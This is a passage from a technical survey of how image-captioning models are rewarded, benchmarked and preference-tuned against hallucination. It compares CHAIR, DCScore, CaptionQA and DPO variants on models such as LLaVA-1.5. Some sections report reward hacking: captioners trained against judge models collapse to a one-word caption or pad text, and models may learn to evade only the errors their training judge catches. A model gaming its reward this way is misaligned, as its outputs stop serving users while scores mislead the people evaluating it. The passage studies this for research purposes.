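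CaptionQA tests whether a caption is useful by having a language model answer questions about an image using only the caption. A caption loses points if it omits a fact that a question asks about, so the benchmark measures a kind of coverage. False details lower the score only when they lead to wrong answers, and a long caption is more likely to include the details needed for right ones. CapArena instead compares captions in pairs and records which one the judge prefers. According to *BalCapRL*, such comparisons can favour fluent but generic captions. The same paper evaluates CapRL-3B, a captioner whose training rewarded it for how well another model could answer questions from its captions. Its captions are three times as long as those of the model it started from, and it gains 12.6 points on CaptionQA but loses 16.6 on CapArena.

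| Benchmark | What it scores | Coverage or length |
|---|---|---|
| CHAIR | False mentions of 80 object classes | Neither |
| POPE | Yes/no answers about objects | Neither |
| AMBER (descriptions) | False object mentions | Separate coverage figure |
| Object HalBench | Descriptions with a false object | F1 added by Liu and colleagues |
| MMHal-Bench | Free-form answers, graded by a judge | Neither |
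| OpenCHAIR | False mentions of any object | Neither |
| DCScore | True and false statements of any kind | Coverage, merged into the final score |
| CaptionQA | Questions answered from the caption alone | Coverage of whatever the questions ask about |
| CapArena | Preference between two captions | Length, where *BalCapRL* reports it |

### Audits of CHAIR and POPE

Feng and colleagues had LLaVA-1.5 describe 500 random COCO images, ran CHAIR on the descriptions, and manually checked the hallucinations it flagged. More than 55 per cent were false positives.

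Part of the problem is that the program counts any mention of an object as a claim that the object is present. A description of seats for passengers to wait in triggers a false alarm for a person, and a caption stating that there are no cars triggers one for a car. The program also counts "orange juice" as an orange and "toilet bowl" as a bowl. An eight-word caption rarely contains phrases like these, but a paragraph contains many of them because longer descriptions include what things are for, what they are made of and what is missing from the scene.

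CHAIR also miscounts because its ground truth is incomplete. People who write a one-sentence caption don't mention the keyboard of a laptop, a small traffic light or the table in the background. When a model correctly mentions an object that the annotations lack, CHAIR counts an error. Rohrbach and colleagues included COCO's object labels to fill such gaps, but the labels evidently don't fill them all. More detailed captions make the problem worse. Feng and colleagues found that models describe smaller objects as a caption goes on, and annotators are most likely to skip small objects.

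Together these effects could make hallucination appear to increase with detail even if it doesn't. Suppose that 4 per cent of a model's object mentions are false, whatever the caption's length. In short captions CHAIR flags 5 per cent of mentions, and a fifth of those flags are false alarms. In long captions it flags 9 per cent, and 55 per cent of those flags are false alarms. The measured rate nearly doubles while the real rate stays at 4 per cent. Whether this happens in practice depends on the false-alarm rate for short captions, and the 55 per cent figure comes from detailed captions by a single model. Feng and colleagues also had an interest in the result because they were proposing a decoding method for detailed captions and new metrics to go with it.

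The audit covered only what CHAIR had flagged, so it did not measure the errors that CHAIR missed. CHAIR cannot detect wrong colours, wrong counts or invented objects outside the 80 COCO classes. It may therefore overstate the number of invented COCO objects in a caption while understating the total number of false claims in that caption.

POPE avoids the parsing problem, but its answers also come from COCO's annotations. Neuhaus and Hein (2025), in *RePOPE*, re-annotated the benchmark's images and found more label errors in some subsets than in others. When they scored models against the corrected labels, the rankings shifted noticeably. Label errors affect the scores of strong models most. When a model gets nearly every question right, a large share of its remaining "errors" may be errors in the labels, so a lead of a point or two over another model means little.

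### Judge models as checkers

Judge models solve some of CHAIR's problems, since they can handle negations such as "no cars" and can check the image for the small traffic light. But their mistakes are harder to trace than those of a synonym list.

Ye, Zeng and colleagues tested DCScore, a judge-based score, by comparing it with experienced annotators' ratings of 500 captions from different models. DCScore's correlation with the ratings was 0.66, compared with 0.42 for the next-best metric and 0.05 for CIDEr. The correlation fell to 0.55 when short COCO-style references replaced the detailed human-written ones, so reference quality matters even for a metric that gives credit for extra details. With references written by GPT-4o, the correlation was 0.65, almost as high as with the detailed human-written ones.

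A correlation of 0.66 means that the score accounts for a little under half of the variation in human ratings of single captions. Agreement is much better for whole models, because errors on single captions average out. Across 13 models, the DCScore ranking had a correlation of 0.90 with a ranking from human votes on image descriptions. DCScore is therefore good for comparing models but much weaker for comparing single captions, which is a concern for training because a reward has to score single captions. The human ratings also judged each caption as a whole, so a judge could match them fairly well without being good at detecting hallucinations in particular.

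*ClaimDiff-RL* includes more direct checks of a judge. Its diagnostic benchmark has 160 images with human captions. Gemini-3-Pro-Preview lists the differences between the human caption and the model's caption, then checks the model's side of each difference against the image. It counts a claim as a hallucination only if the image contradicts it, so ambiguous claims don't count and the estimate is conservative. Facts that appear only in the human caption count as omissions. The researchers report the average number of hallucinations and omissions per image. They deliberately don't divide by caption length because they think a wordy caption with more false claims should score worse.

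Three human experts checked about 300 of the judge's labels and agreed with 87 per cent of them. Given the sample size, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 83 to 91 per cent. As in the audit of CHAIR, the experts checked only labels the judge had produced, so the 87 per cent doesn't account for hallucinations the judge missed.

The researchers found some indirect evidence of miscounting when they also ran the judge without the human caption, on the same captions from one trained model. The average number of hallucinations it found fell from 1.52 to 0.97 per image, and omissions fell from 0.80 to 0.44. The number of images in which it found at least one hallucination fell from 111 to 77. Since the captions had not changed, the judge must either have missed errors without the reference or reported false ones with it. The researchers favour the first explanation, that a reference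 leads the judge to check things it otherwise wouldn't. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because one prompt asks for differences between two captions and the other asks for a list of all the claims in one.

If the higher count is right, a judge without a reference misses at least 36 per cent of false claims, so a benchmark that relies on it understates hallucination. Using the same judge in a reward would reduce a nominal penalty of 1 to about 0.28.

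Across 480 captions, the rank correlation between Gemini's counts and those of a second judge, GPT-5.2, was 0.537 for hallucinations and 0.334 for omissions. Without the human caption, the correlations fell to 0.377 and 0.284. Agreement on omissions is probably lower because the judges first have to decide which facts are important enough to mention, whereas a false claim already appears in the caption. At these levels of correlation, two judges will often disagree about which of two captions has more errors, even if they agree on the averages.

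The judges also agreed less about models that had gone through reinforcement learning. For hallucinations, the correlation was 0.651 for the model before this training and about 0.46 and 0.45 for two versions after it. *ClaimDiff-RL* attributes the difference to the remaining errors being subtler, which is plausible. But Gemini-3-Pro-Preview also provided the reward during training, so the models may have learned to avoid the errors that Gemini detects while still making others that GPT-5.2 would detect. The drop could also be purely statistical, since correlations tend to fall when most captions have few errors and the counts vary less. The published figures don't separate these explanations, but they are a good reason to evaluate a model with a different judge from the one that provided its training reward.

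### Scores of recent proprietary models

The results table in *BalCapRL*, from May 2026, includes four proprietary models. The last column gives the average length of their captions on CapArena.

| Model | DCScore | CaptionQA | CapArena | Caption length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 45.8 | 78.7 | 10.3 | 83 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash | 59.9 | 83.9 | 81.2 | 197 |
| GPT-5.4 | 66.5 | 89.2 | 82.2 | 220 |
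| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.8 | 90.0 | 79.8 | 362 |

On DCScore and CaptionQA, the models rank in order of caption length. On CapArena, Gemini 3.1 Pro is slightly behind the other two recent models, although its captions are by far the longest. The newer models are probably better at identifying what is in an image and also write longer captions, and the table can't show how much each contributes to their scores.

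Nor does it show how often any of these models hallucinates. A score of about 68 could come from a precision of 95 per cent and a recall of 53 per cent, which means one claim in twenty is false, or from 75 and 62 per cent, which means one in four is. DCScore also uses GPT-4o as the checker, which adds some uncertainty because GPT-4o may misjudge fine details that a newer model has described correctly. *BalCapRL* also proposes its own combined score, the harmonic mean of precision, coverage and writing quality, with GPT-5.4 as the judge. Gemini 3.1 Pro leads on that score too, by 73.0 to 70.9, so GPT-5.4 did not rank itself first. But this combined score doesn't show the error rate either.

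### Detail and hallucination after the audits

The audit by Feng and colleagues undermines much of the older evidence that detail increases hallucination. If more than half of the errors CHAIR flags in detailed captions are false alarms, its absolute figures for those captions are unreliable, and so are comparisons of short and long captions that depend on it. Per-caption figures would rise with length anyway, so they can't show that a model becomes less accurate per claim.

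The finding that errors are more common towards the end of a caption is better supported, because it doesn't depend on CHAIR alone. Sun and colleagues used M-HalDetect, a set of 16,000 InstructBLIP captions in which people had marked the accurate and inaccurate passages, and found that the inaccurate ones were concentrated in the later parts. Human annotators can interpret "orange juice" correctly and recognize a traffic light that COCO doesn't list. However, InstructBLIP is an old model, and the later parts of a caption also tend to deal with smaller objects. The later claims could have been less reliable because of their position or because they were harder to get right.

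The trade-off between errors and coverage in tuned models also still holds, in a weaker form. OPA-DPO lowers Cover on AMBER from 50.0 to 45.2, so its captions do mention fewer of the annotated objects. The fall in Chair from 7.1 to 2.4 is harder to interpret. AMBER has its own annotations, but if its matching produces false alarms as CHAIR's does, a model that writes plainer captions will trigger fewer of them. Some of the fall could then come from plainer wording rather than fewer invented objects.

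GPT-4V covers more of the annotated objects than the untuned LLaVA-1.5-7B, 67 per cent against 50, and a smaller share of the objects it mentions are counted as false, 4.6 per cent against 7.1. If detailed captions attract more false alarms, GPT-4V's real advantage is larger than these figures suggest. A more capable model can therefore mention more objects than a weaker one and still have a lower error rate per object. Comparing a single model before and after a change in reward requires separate counts of false claims and omissions, preferably from a judge that had no part in the training.

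## Training runs that reward detail

Researchers can test whether a reward adds false claims by training the same captioner with different rewards and comparing the captions. Published experiments have rewarded detail in several ways. The oldest is overlap with reference captions, which gives a caption a higher score if it contains more of what people wrote about the image. Human or model raters can also reward detail, since a rater may choose the fuller of two captions without checking every claim in it. More recently, developers have rewarded usefulness, measured by how many questions about an image another model can answer from the caption alone. This favours detail because the captioner isn't given the questions in advance. At least one group has also rewarded the number of claims directly.

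### What raters and users prefer

People don't always want more detail. The blind users in the study by MacLeod and colleagues differed on whether coverage or correctness mattered more. Rohrbach and colleagues also cite a movie-description competition in which human judges cared more about correctness than specificity. In their own test, crowdworkers rated captions from five models for each of 500 images. CIDEr's correlation with the ratings was 0.28, rising to 0.32 when the researchers added a term for the absence of invented objects. So the raters marked captions down for invented objects, though other qualities evidently mattered too.

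Rewards from judge models can strongly favor short captions or long ones. In *CapRL++*, Yang, Xing and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small open model from Alibaba, with rewards from two different judge models. With a judge called UnifiedReward-2.0, the captions kept getting shorter until the model wrote only a colon followed by the word "description". The researchers think this judge was trained on too many short captions. When Qwen2.5-VL-3B itself was the judge, the captions became long and only weakly connected to the image. That looks like embellishment, but the researchers didn't report how many claims were false.

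CapArena's pairwise comparisons don't simply favour length. *BalCapRL* reports that GPT-4o scores higher than Qwen2.5-VL-3B even though its captions are shorter. But GPT-4o is a much stronger model, so this is weak evidence of how the judge would treat two captions of equal quality.

### Captioners trained on overlap with human captions

CIDEr compares the words and short phrases of a caption with those in several human captions of the same image, and gives rarer phrases more weight. An invented object can lower the score, but a caption can still score well if enough of its other words match the human captions, as the one with the invented bench did.

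In 2018, developers usually trained captioners in two stages. They first trained the model on human captions with cross-entropy, the standard loss for supervised fine-tuning. They then used self-critical sequence training, a reinforcement learning method, to raise its CIDEr score directly. Rohrbach and colleagues compared five captioners with and without the second stage. The table gives the percentage of captions with an invented object, according to CHAIR.

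| Captioner | Cross-entropy | CIDEr training | Change in CIDEr |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRCN | 17.7 | 17.7 | +2.2 |
| FC | 15.4 | 14.4 | +8.1 |
| Att2In | 10.8 | 12.2 | +4.7 |
| TopDown | 8.4 | 13.6 | +9.6 |
| TopDown-BB | 8.3 | 10.4 | +6.9 |

CIDEr rose for all five captioners, but invented objects became more common in the captions of only three. The test set has about 5,000 images, so TopDown's increase means roughly 260 more captions with an invented object, far more than sampling error would produce. FC's one-point improvement could easily be chance. The three captioners that got worse are the ones with attention, which lets a model focus on particular regions of the image, and they had the fewest errors to begin with.

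One possible reason is that CIDEr penalises invented objects more reliably in some models' captions than in others'. Rohrbach and colleagues measured how well a caption's CIDEr score predicted the absence of invented objects, and found correlations of 0.26 for FC, 0.23 for Att2In and 0.19 for TopDown. The effect of CIDEr training followed the same order, from slightly helpful for FC to harmful for TopDown. However, none of the correlations is strong, and three models are too few to establish a pattern.

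Caption length probably doesn't explain the increase. These captions average about nine words, and Rohrbach and colleagues found no obvious relation between a model's average caption length and its hallucination rate. Decoding does affect the rate. They generated the captions in the table using beam search with a beam of five, which keeps the five most probable partial captions at each step. With a beam of one, the share of the CIDEr-trained Att2In's captions that had an invented object fell from 12.2 to 10.8 per cent, and 10.8 per cent was also the rate for the cross-entropy version with a beam of five. Some of the harm may therefore come from searching more widely for captions to which the CIDEr-trained model assigns high probability.

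A different training objective had the opposite effect. Rohrbach and colleagues also examined a captioner trained against a discriminator, a second network that learns to tell human captions from machine ones. The share of captions with an invented object fell from 10.7 to 8.2 per cent, and the CIDEr score fell from 100.4 to 79.3. An object that isn't in the image probably makes a caption easy to recognise as machine-written, so this objective penalises invented objects more than CIDEr does.

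These models were small by later standards. In *Plausible May Not Be Faithful*, Dai, Liu and colleagues (2022) repeated the comparison with models first trained on 6.5 million to 21 million image-text pairs. They tested the models on COCO, and two of them also on NoCaps, a collection of images chosen to include many kinds of object that COCO's captions don't cover. The figures are again percentages of captions with an invented object.

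| Model | COCO, before → after CIDEr training | NoCaps, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| OSCAR Base | 13.0 → 13.5 | not reported |
| VinVL Base | 10.0 → 10.9 | 21.2 → 32.1 |
| VinVL Large | 10.5 → 10.6 | not reported |
| OFA Large | 8.9 → 8.1 | 10.2 → 12.4 |

CIDEr training made little difference to object hallucination on familiar images, and OFA Large even improved. On unfamiliar images, both models hallucinated more, VinVL Base by almost 11 points, even though their CIDEr scores on those images rose.

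This is roughly what the argument about guessing predicts. The CIDEr training used COCO images, where a plausible guess about a kitchen or a street is often right. If the models learned to add likely details in general, they would make more errors on images they recognise less well. Dai and colleagues similarly suggest that CIDEr training leads models to risk more detailed statements. In one of their examples, OFA Large first described "a dresser with a bunch of drawers on it". After CIDEr training, it described a chest of drawers with a mirror on top, but there was no mirror.

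The mirror appeared in the caption only after the reward changed, so the reward contributed to the error. But Dai and colleagues did not test whether OFA Large could detect that there was no mirror. CIDEr also rewards phrases that resemble the reference captions rather than detail in general, so the training may have strengthened a language prior that associates dressers with mirrors.

### Rewarding the number of claims

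FeedQuill, a training method that Ye, Zeng and colleagues introduced alongside DCScore, provides a more direct test because it has one reward for accuracy and another for the number of claims. It works as follows:

1. A vision-language model writes several different captions of each image.
2. A language model splits each caption into statements, as in DCScore.
3. Several open vision-language models look at the image and answer yes or no to whether each statement is correct.
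4. The researchers build two sets of caption pairs. In one, the preferred caption has the larger share of correct statements, which they call $c_p$. In the other, it has the larger number of statements, $c_r$, whether or not these are correct.
5. They train a separate reward model on each set.
6. PPO then trains the captioner on 100,000 images, with the reward $c_p + 0.5\,c_r$.

Ye, Zeng and colleagues added the second reward because captions with fewer hallucinations are often less helpful. If FeedQuill added the raw numbers, the long faulty caption of the man with the cell phone would score highest, at 3.67, compared with 3 for the long accurate one and 2 for the short one. In the actual method, $c_p$ and $c_r$ are the outputs of the two reward models, which are trained on rankings and each have their own scale, so the weight of 0.5 doesn't correspond to any particular penalty for a false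 claim.

Ye, Zeng and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5 with each reward alone and with both together to see what each contributed. They scored the results with DCScore on DeCapBench, their own benchmark.

| Reward | LLaVA-1.5-7B | LLaVA-1.5-13B |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 24.50 | 25.55 |
| Correct share only | 25.21 | 26.23 |
| Number of claims only | 10.03 | 15.11 |
| Both | 34.52 | 37.73 |

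Rewarding only the number of claims cut the 7B model's score by more than half and the 13B model's by about 40 per cent. Rewarding only the share of claims that were correct had almost no effect. Combining the two rewards raised the score by 10 points for the 7B model and 12 for the 13B model. The count reward therefore helped only when combined with the accuracy reward, where it added 9.3 points to the 7B model's score.

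The fall in the score fits the prediction that a model will make poorly supported claims if it isn't penalized for errors. But the score combines precision and recall, and a model can also make more claims by repeating itself. Ye, Zeng and colleagues attribute the fall to the lack of a precision constraint. It isn't clear from their appendix how much of the fall came from invented claims and how much from repetition, because it gives no caption lengths, sample captions or separate precision and recall figures for the count-only models.

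The scoring method narrows down the possible causes. An F1 score is never lower than the smaller of precision and recall, so a score of about 10 means that typically one of the two was around 10 per cent or less. Repeating true statements can't cause this by itself, because precision and recall stay the same or rise if the scorer counts each repetition, and don't change if it merges them. The score could collapse if most of the statements were false or meaningless, or if repetition replaced facts that the model used to mention. The model may also have repeated false statements. For example, ten different descriptions of one invented television would count as ten errors, even though the model invented only one object.

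The count-only models also got worse at tasks other than captioning. On LLaVA-W, where a GPT model grades answers to questions and requests about images, the 7B model fell from 65.3 to 46.2 and the 13B model from 72.8 to 56.9. This suggests that the training damaged the models' writing or use of images more generally, and didn't just add objects to their captions. So the ablation is strong evidence that an unchecked count reward makes captions worse, but weaker evidence about how many more objects it makes a model invent.

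FeedQuill's combined reward also raised three newer models' DeCapBench scores by 12 to 17 points. All five models scored better on mmHal-V, a set of questions designed to detect hallucination. Models rewarded for detail can therefore still make fewer errors, at least when answering questions, if the reward also checks accuracy. But DeCapBench probably favours FeedQuill, because it splits captions into statements and verifies them in much the same way as the training does, although the training uses open models as checkers and the evaluation uses GPT-4o. Ye, Zeng and colleagues ran the count-only test only on LLaVA-1.5, so a stronger starting model might not have collapsed in the same way.

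### Rewarding captions that answer questions

CapRL uses multiple-choice questions about an image to measure how useful its caption is. A language model that can't see the image answers the questions from the caption alone, and the share of correct answers is the caption's reward in GRPO. For example, a caption that mentions a red frisbee lets the language model correctly answer a question about the frisbee's colour.

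Yang and colleagues extended the method to video as CapRL++. They keep only questions that a vision-language model answers correctly with the image and wrongly without it, so that the language model can't rely on general knowledge. They also shuffle the answer options and average the reward over eight rounds of questions, because language models tend to favour options in certain positions. Training with one question per image raised the average score on five image benchmarks from 40.6 to 48.0, and training with three raised it only slightly further, to 48.5.

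As on CaptionQA, a false claim lowers the score only if it leads to a wrong answer, and even then the penalty is mild. Suppose a question about a detail has four options and the language model picks one at random when the caption doesn't help. Leaving the detail out earns 0.25 points on average, while stating it earns $p$, the probability that it is right. Guessing therefore raises the expected score whenever $p$ is above 0.25, which corresponds to a penalty of $\lambda = 1/3$. The filtering may lower this threshold further, because it selects questions that models tend to get wrong without the image.

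The training did produce much longer captions. *BalCapRL* includes an independent test of CapRL-3B, the model that the original CapRL researchers trained from Qwen2.5-VL-3B.

| | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | CapRL-3B | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average caption length | 131 | 403 | +272 |
| CaptionQA | 70.0 | 82.6 | +12.6 |
| DCScore | 43.3 | 48.6 | +5.3 |
| CapArena | −34.0 | −50.6 | −16.6 |

The largest gain is on CaptionQA, which tests nearly the same thing the reward measured. The loss on CapArena fits *BalCapRL*'s explanation that the captions are too long and less fluent. DCScore matters more here because it penalises false statements and was not used in training. Its rise shows that a captioner can triple the length of its captions and still improve on accuracy and coverage combined.

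A higher DCScore doesn't mean the captions became more accurate. A score of about 43 could come from a precision of 85 per cent and a recall of 29 per cent. If precision then fell to 70 per cent and recall rose to 37 per cent, the score would rise to about 48, although the share of false claims had doubled. Even if precision stayed the same, a caption with three times as many claims would contain three times as many false ones.

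Yang and colleagues do report separate scores for the image version of CapRL++, which also started from Qwen2.5-VL-3B. On the HAT benchmark, coverage rose from 59.3 to 73.7 and factuality from 79.3 to 80.5. For images, the reward seems to have added a lot of detail without making the captions less factual. This may be because the base model could already recognise many details that it didn't normally mention, so the reward could lead it to add true claims before encouraging guesses. Answering questions correctly also requires the right colour or number, and training may have made the captioner better at extracting these.

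Precision on video captions fell after CapRL++ training. Yang and colleagues used Dream-1K and CaReBench, two benchmarks that compare a caption with reference facts, to test Qwen3-VL-4B before and after the training. The last column is a rough estimate of the share of added claims that were true.

| Benchmark | Recall | Precision | True share of added claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dream-1K | 33.4 → 45.4 | 89.4 → 82.3 | 67% |
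| CaReBench, actions | 23.9 → 40.6 | 81.5 → 70.5 | 59% |
| CaReBench, objects | 29.9 → 54.8 | 80.3 → 70.6 | 62% |

The original model's captions included 29.9 of every 100 reference facts about objects, which at a precision of 80.3 per cent took about 37 claims. The trained model's captions included 54.8 in about 78 claims, so they contained about 40 more claims, of which 25 were true. This estimate assumes that precision and recall count the same kind of claim, and that the trained model kept the claims the original one would have made.

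On these figures, the added claims were less accurate than the original ones, as expected from the argument about guessing. Yang and colleagues attribute the lower precision partly to occasional hallucinations in longer captions and partly to correct details missing from the references. The second effect would make the added claims look less accurate than they are. Gemini-3-Flash wrote the new references for Dream-1K and helped write the questions used in training, so the references may favour the kinds of detail the captioner learned to include.

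CapRL++ uses a separate reward to limit caption length. Captions of up to 2,048 tokens get the full length reward, which then falls linearly to zero at 3,072 tokens. This is meant to stop the captioner from writing ever longer text to raise the chance of covering the answer to a question. When Yang and colleagues trained without the length reward, captions kept growing and became repetitive, and more than 30 per cent of them reached the output limit. With the length reward, captions were shorter, the model performed about as well on several video benchmarks, and generating captions during training was about 9 per cent faster.

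This reward reduces padding but doesn't measure whether claims are true. The 2,048-token limit allows about 1,500 English words, which is enough to include many invented objects. The average CapRL-3B caption is probably much shorter.

### Attributing a change to the reward

FeedQuill's ablation varies the reward but keeps the starting model and training procedure the same, so the reward almost certainly caused the large differences between the trained models. The same reasoning applies to the Qwen2.5-VL-3B runs, where one judge model pushed captions to be very short and another pushed them to be very long. The researchers report only one result for each variant, so a small difference, such as the 0.7 points that FeedQuill gained from the accuracy reward alone, could be due to chance. Comparing CapRL-3B with its base model is less conclusive, because the trained model also had extra practice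 at describing images. A control with the same amount of training and a different reward would help separate the effect of the reward from that of the extra practice.

All of these experiments used open models with at most 13 billion parameters. Larger proprietary models may be able to add more accurate detail before they start hallucinating, and their developers may use better checks on accuracy. The results for OFA Large, which improved on COCO but got worse on NoCaps, suggest that tests of stronger models should include unfamiliar images.

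## Preference tuning against hallucination

Rewarding detail can lead a model to say too much, while preference tuning against hallucination can lead it to say too little. Most methods use DPO on pairs whose preferred response has fewer errors. If that response also tends to be the shorter or vaguer one, the model can do well in training by describing less.

Nearly all the evidence comes from LLaVA-1.5, a 2023 model that is far weaker than current ones. Even papers from 2026 use it, because it lets researchers compare a new method with a dozen older ones on the same model. The error rates below are therefore outdated, but the comparisons still show how different kinds of preference pairs affect a captioner.

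### Where the pairs come from

LLaVA-RLHF, the model from *Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF*, learned from human comparisons of whole responses. An annotator comparing the long accurate and long faulty captions of the man with the cell phone would mark the faulty one, which mentions a television, as more hallucinated. The reward model also receives factual text, so it can check the mention of a television against that text.

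RLHF-V uses human corrections instead. An annotator would change "two potted plants" to "a potted plant" and delete the television. The corrected caption becomes the preferred response and the original becomes the rejected one, so the two differ only where the model was wrong.

Human labels are expensive, and HA-DPO and POVID avoid them by creating errors deliberately. According to Ye and colleagues, who developed FeedQuill, these methods perturb the image or prompt, or insert false statements into responses. Such a method could take the accurate caption, add "there is a television behind him" and use the result as the rejected response. The developer already knows which claim is false, so nobody has to check the image.

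Other methods use models to check the captions. RLAIF-V combines feedback from several open models. When the captioner writes two captions, the one with more false claims, according to these models, becomes the rejected response. CSR ranks responses by how well they match the image. With either method, a caption that mentions a nonexistent television should be rejected, provided the scoring model can tell that it isn't there.

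Preference labels can also come from a benchmark. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs via Object-aware Preference Optimization* (Compagnoni, Caffagni et al., 2025) presents CHAIR-DPO, which has the model answer a question twice and uses an object detector to list what is in the image. In one example, the question is what a soccer player is doing with the ball. One answer is that he is passing it to a teammate, and the other is that he is sending it towards a bench where the coach is sitting. The second answer is rejected because the bench raises its CHAIR score. Discarding pairs with equal scores removes nearly 90 per cent of the data and leaves about 70,000 pairs for LLaVA-1.5-7B.

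OPA-DPO and OViP focus on the model's own errors. OPA-DPO edits the model's responses so that the training pairs stay close to what it would write. For instance, a caption that mentions a television missing from the photograph could be the rejected response, and the same caption without the television the preferred one. OViP (Liu and colleagues) creates new pairs throughout training. The current version of the model writes 16 answers to each question, and a language model scores them against a reference answer. Two answers form a pair only if their scores are far apart, the better score is high enough and the worse score is low enough. An image generator then draws the scene that the wrong answer describes. In the television example, it would draw a room with a television, and training would make the accurate caption less probable for that picture than for the real photograph.

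DPO treats each response as a whole, although an error may be only a word or two. Sarkar, Ebrahimi and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Object Hallucination in MLLMs via Data-Augmented Phrase-Level Alignment*, train a model called HALVA with a loss that compares only the phrases that differ. One of their pairs contrasts "A young man in a white shirt" with "A young woman in a black dress". If $c_i$ is a correct phrase, $h_i$ the hallucinated phrase that replaces it and $N$ the number of replacements, the loss is

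$$\mathcal{L}_a = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} -\log\frac{p(c_i)}{p(c_i)+p(h_i)}.$$

If the model gives "white shirt" a probability of 0.1 and "black dress" 0.3, the loss for that phrase is 1.39. If the probabilities are swapped, the loss is 0.29. A separate penalty keeps the model close to its starting point on ordinary responses. The token-level detective reward model (TLDR) gives finer-grained feedback, on each token.

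*Joint Multimodal Preference Optimization for Fine-Grained Visual-Textual Alignment* (Kim and Yoon, 2026) presents JoMPO, which also pairs images. One pair shows a monarch butterfly facing left and a similar one facing right, each with its own description. Each description is preferred for its own image and rejected for the other, so favouring shorter responses gains nothing in this part of the training. Kim and Yoon found about 5,000 such pairs by searching for images that CLIP, the vision encoder in LLaVA-1.5, represents almost identically but another encoder, DINOv2, does not. The pairs therefore concentrate on differences that LLaVA-1.5 has trouble detecting.

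### Why the model's own errors teach more

Training on a preference pair does little to reduce hallucination if the model would almost never write the rejected response. Suppose a model wrongly mentions a television in 30 of every 100 captions of living rooms, and an elephant in one caption in a million. Making both errors ten times rarer removes 27 false televisions per 100 captions and practically no elephants. DPO doesn't adjust for this difference in frequency. When training starts, the model is identical to its frozen reference, so both log-ratios in the loss are zero and a pair about elephants has as much weight as one about televisions.

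Constructed errors can also have telltale patterns that a model learns instead of learning to check the image. Ye and colleagues trained a separate reward model on each of six preference datasets, then tested how often it picked the preferred response in held-out pairs from all six. The last column below averages the results on the five datasets that the reward model had not trained on. (STIC is another method that perturbs images and prompts.)

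| Training dataset | Accuracy on the same dataset | Average on the other five |
|---|---|---|
| HA-DPO | 93.5 | 50.3 |
| RLHF-V | 94.7 | 54.7 |
| POVID | 99.5 | 46.9 |
| CSR | 87.5 | 50.0 |
| RLAIF-V | 68.1 | 63.8 |
| STIC | 99.9 | 45.6 |

Most of these reward models do hardly better on unfamiliar pairs than random guessing, which would score 50 per cent. The one trained on POVID is almost perfect on POVID's own pairs but picks the preferred response in only 33 per cent of HA-DPO's. A score so far below 50 suggests that it relies on some surface feature, perhaps length or style, that goes with good responses in one dataset and bad ones in the other. A reward model trained on FeedQuill's data averaged 75.2 per cent across all six datasets, or 71.3 per cent with only 10,000 training pairs. Some of the preference labels are probably wrong, so even a perfect hallucination detector would not score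 100 per cent.

Liu and colleagues compared fixed and fresh pairs more directly. One version of their DPO training used responses sampled from the model before training began, and the other sampled new ones throughout. The fresh pairs did better by at least 4 points on an index that adds up rescaled gains on five benchmarks. In a second round of training, results declined for the methods that did not sample continuously and improved for those that did. The index is their own, but a plausible explanation for the results is that, as the model improves, more and more of the pairs in a fixed dataset are about errors it no longer makes.

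One result of Ye and colleagues seems to conflict with this. FeedQuill raised LLaVA-1.5-13B's DeCapBench score from 25.6 to 26.3 when it used only the model's own responses, to 34.8 with only other models' responses, and to 37.7 with both. But FeedQuill uses these responses to train the reward model, and PPO then trains the captioner on its own captions. The reward model may therefore benefit from seeing many kinds of caption even though the captioner still learns from its own mistakes.

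### Six versions of LLaVA-1.5-7B

Ye and colleagues also trained LLaVA-1.5-7B on several of these datasets and measured the results with CHAIR, where lower is better, and DeCapBench, where higher is better.

| Training | CHAIR per caption | CHAIR per object | DeCapBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.8 | 25.3 | 24.50 |
| HA-DPO | 49.3 | 25.5 | 22.45 |
| POVID | 31.8 | 5.4 | 23.54 |
| CSR | 15.7 | 7.9 | 23.70 |
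| RLAIF-V | 8.5 | 4.3 | 28.21 |
| FeedQuill | 5.1 | 2.6 | 34.52 |

CSR cuts the share of captions with an invented object by two thirds and POVID cuts it by one third, yet both slightly lower the DeCapBench score. DeCapBench also covers attributes and omissions, so the tuned models may have left out more facts or made other kinds of error. Even a small loss of coverage would be enough to lower the score. For example, an untuned score of 24.5 could come from 60 per cent precision and 15.4 per cent recall. If tuning raised precision to 80 per cent, halving the share of false claims, but lowered recall to 13.9 per cent, the score would fall to 23.7.

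FeedQuill's score of 34.5 can't come from accuracy alone. If recall had stayed at 15.4 per cent, even perfect precision would have raised the score only to 26.7, so the model must have described much more of the image correctly. A reward for the number of claims would be expected to have this effect, although DeCapBench scores captions by much the same procedure used in FeedQuill's training.

The ranking of the older methods is much less certain. Sarkar and colleagues tested the released HA-DPO model and found invented objects in 38.2 per cent of its captions, compared with a published 50.0 per cent for the untuned model. Liu and colleagues measured a similar fall on Object HalBench, from 51.4 to 37.2 per cent. But Kim and Yoon, who took most of their baseline results from the OPA-DPO paper, report a fall only from 55.7 to 54.0 per cent on the same benchmark. Results for POVID vary just as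 much, with 31.8 per cent in Ye and colleagues' test, 35.9 in Kim and Yoon's table and 50.7 in Compagnoni and colleagues' table.

Differences in setup probably explain some of this variation. Ye and colleagues trained LLaVA on each dataset themselves, whereas others tested released models. The benchmarks also use different prompts and different ways of finding objects in a caption. The columns labelled CHAIR in the table above may come from Object HalBench, because the untuned model's scores (47.8 and 25.3) are closer to those that Compagnoni and colleagues report for Object HalBench (47.4 and 25.6) than to their CHAIR scores on COCO (50.6 and 13.9). Either way, a ten-point gap between two methods from different papers is little evidence that one is better.

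### Do tuned models hallucinate less because they say less?

Few of these comparisons give caption lengths, but Sarkar and colleagues do, which allows a rough test of how much length matters. The last column of the table below estimates how many captions would contain an invented object if tuning had only made them shorter. The estimate assumes that the number of objects falls in proportion to length and that each object has the same independent chance of being wrong as before. The EOS method changes the supervised training loss instead of using preference pairs.

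| Model | Average length | Captions with an invented object | Expected from length alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 100.6 | 50.0% | – |
| EOS | 79.7 | 40.2% | 42.3% |
| HA-DPO | 91.0 | 38.2% | 46.6% |
| HALVA | 92.2 | 41.4% | 47.0% |

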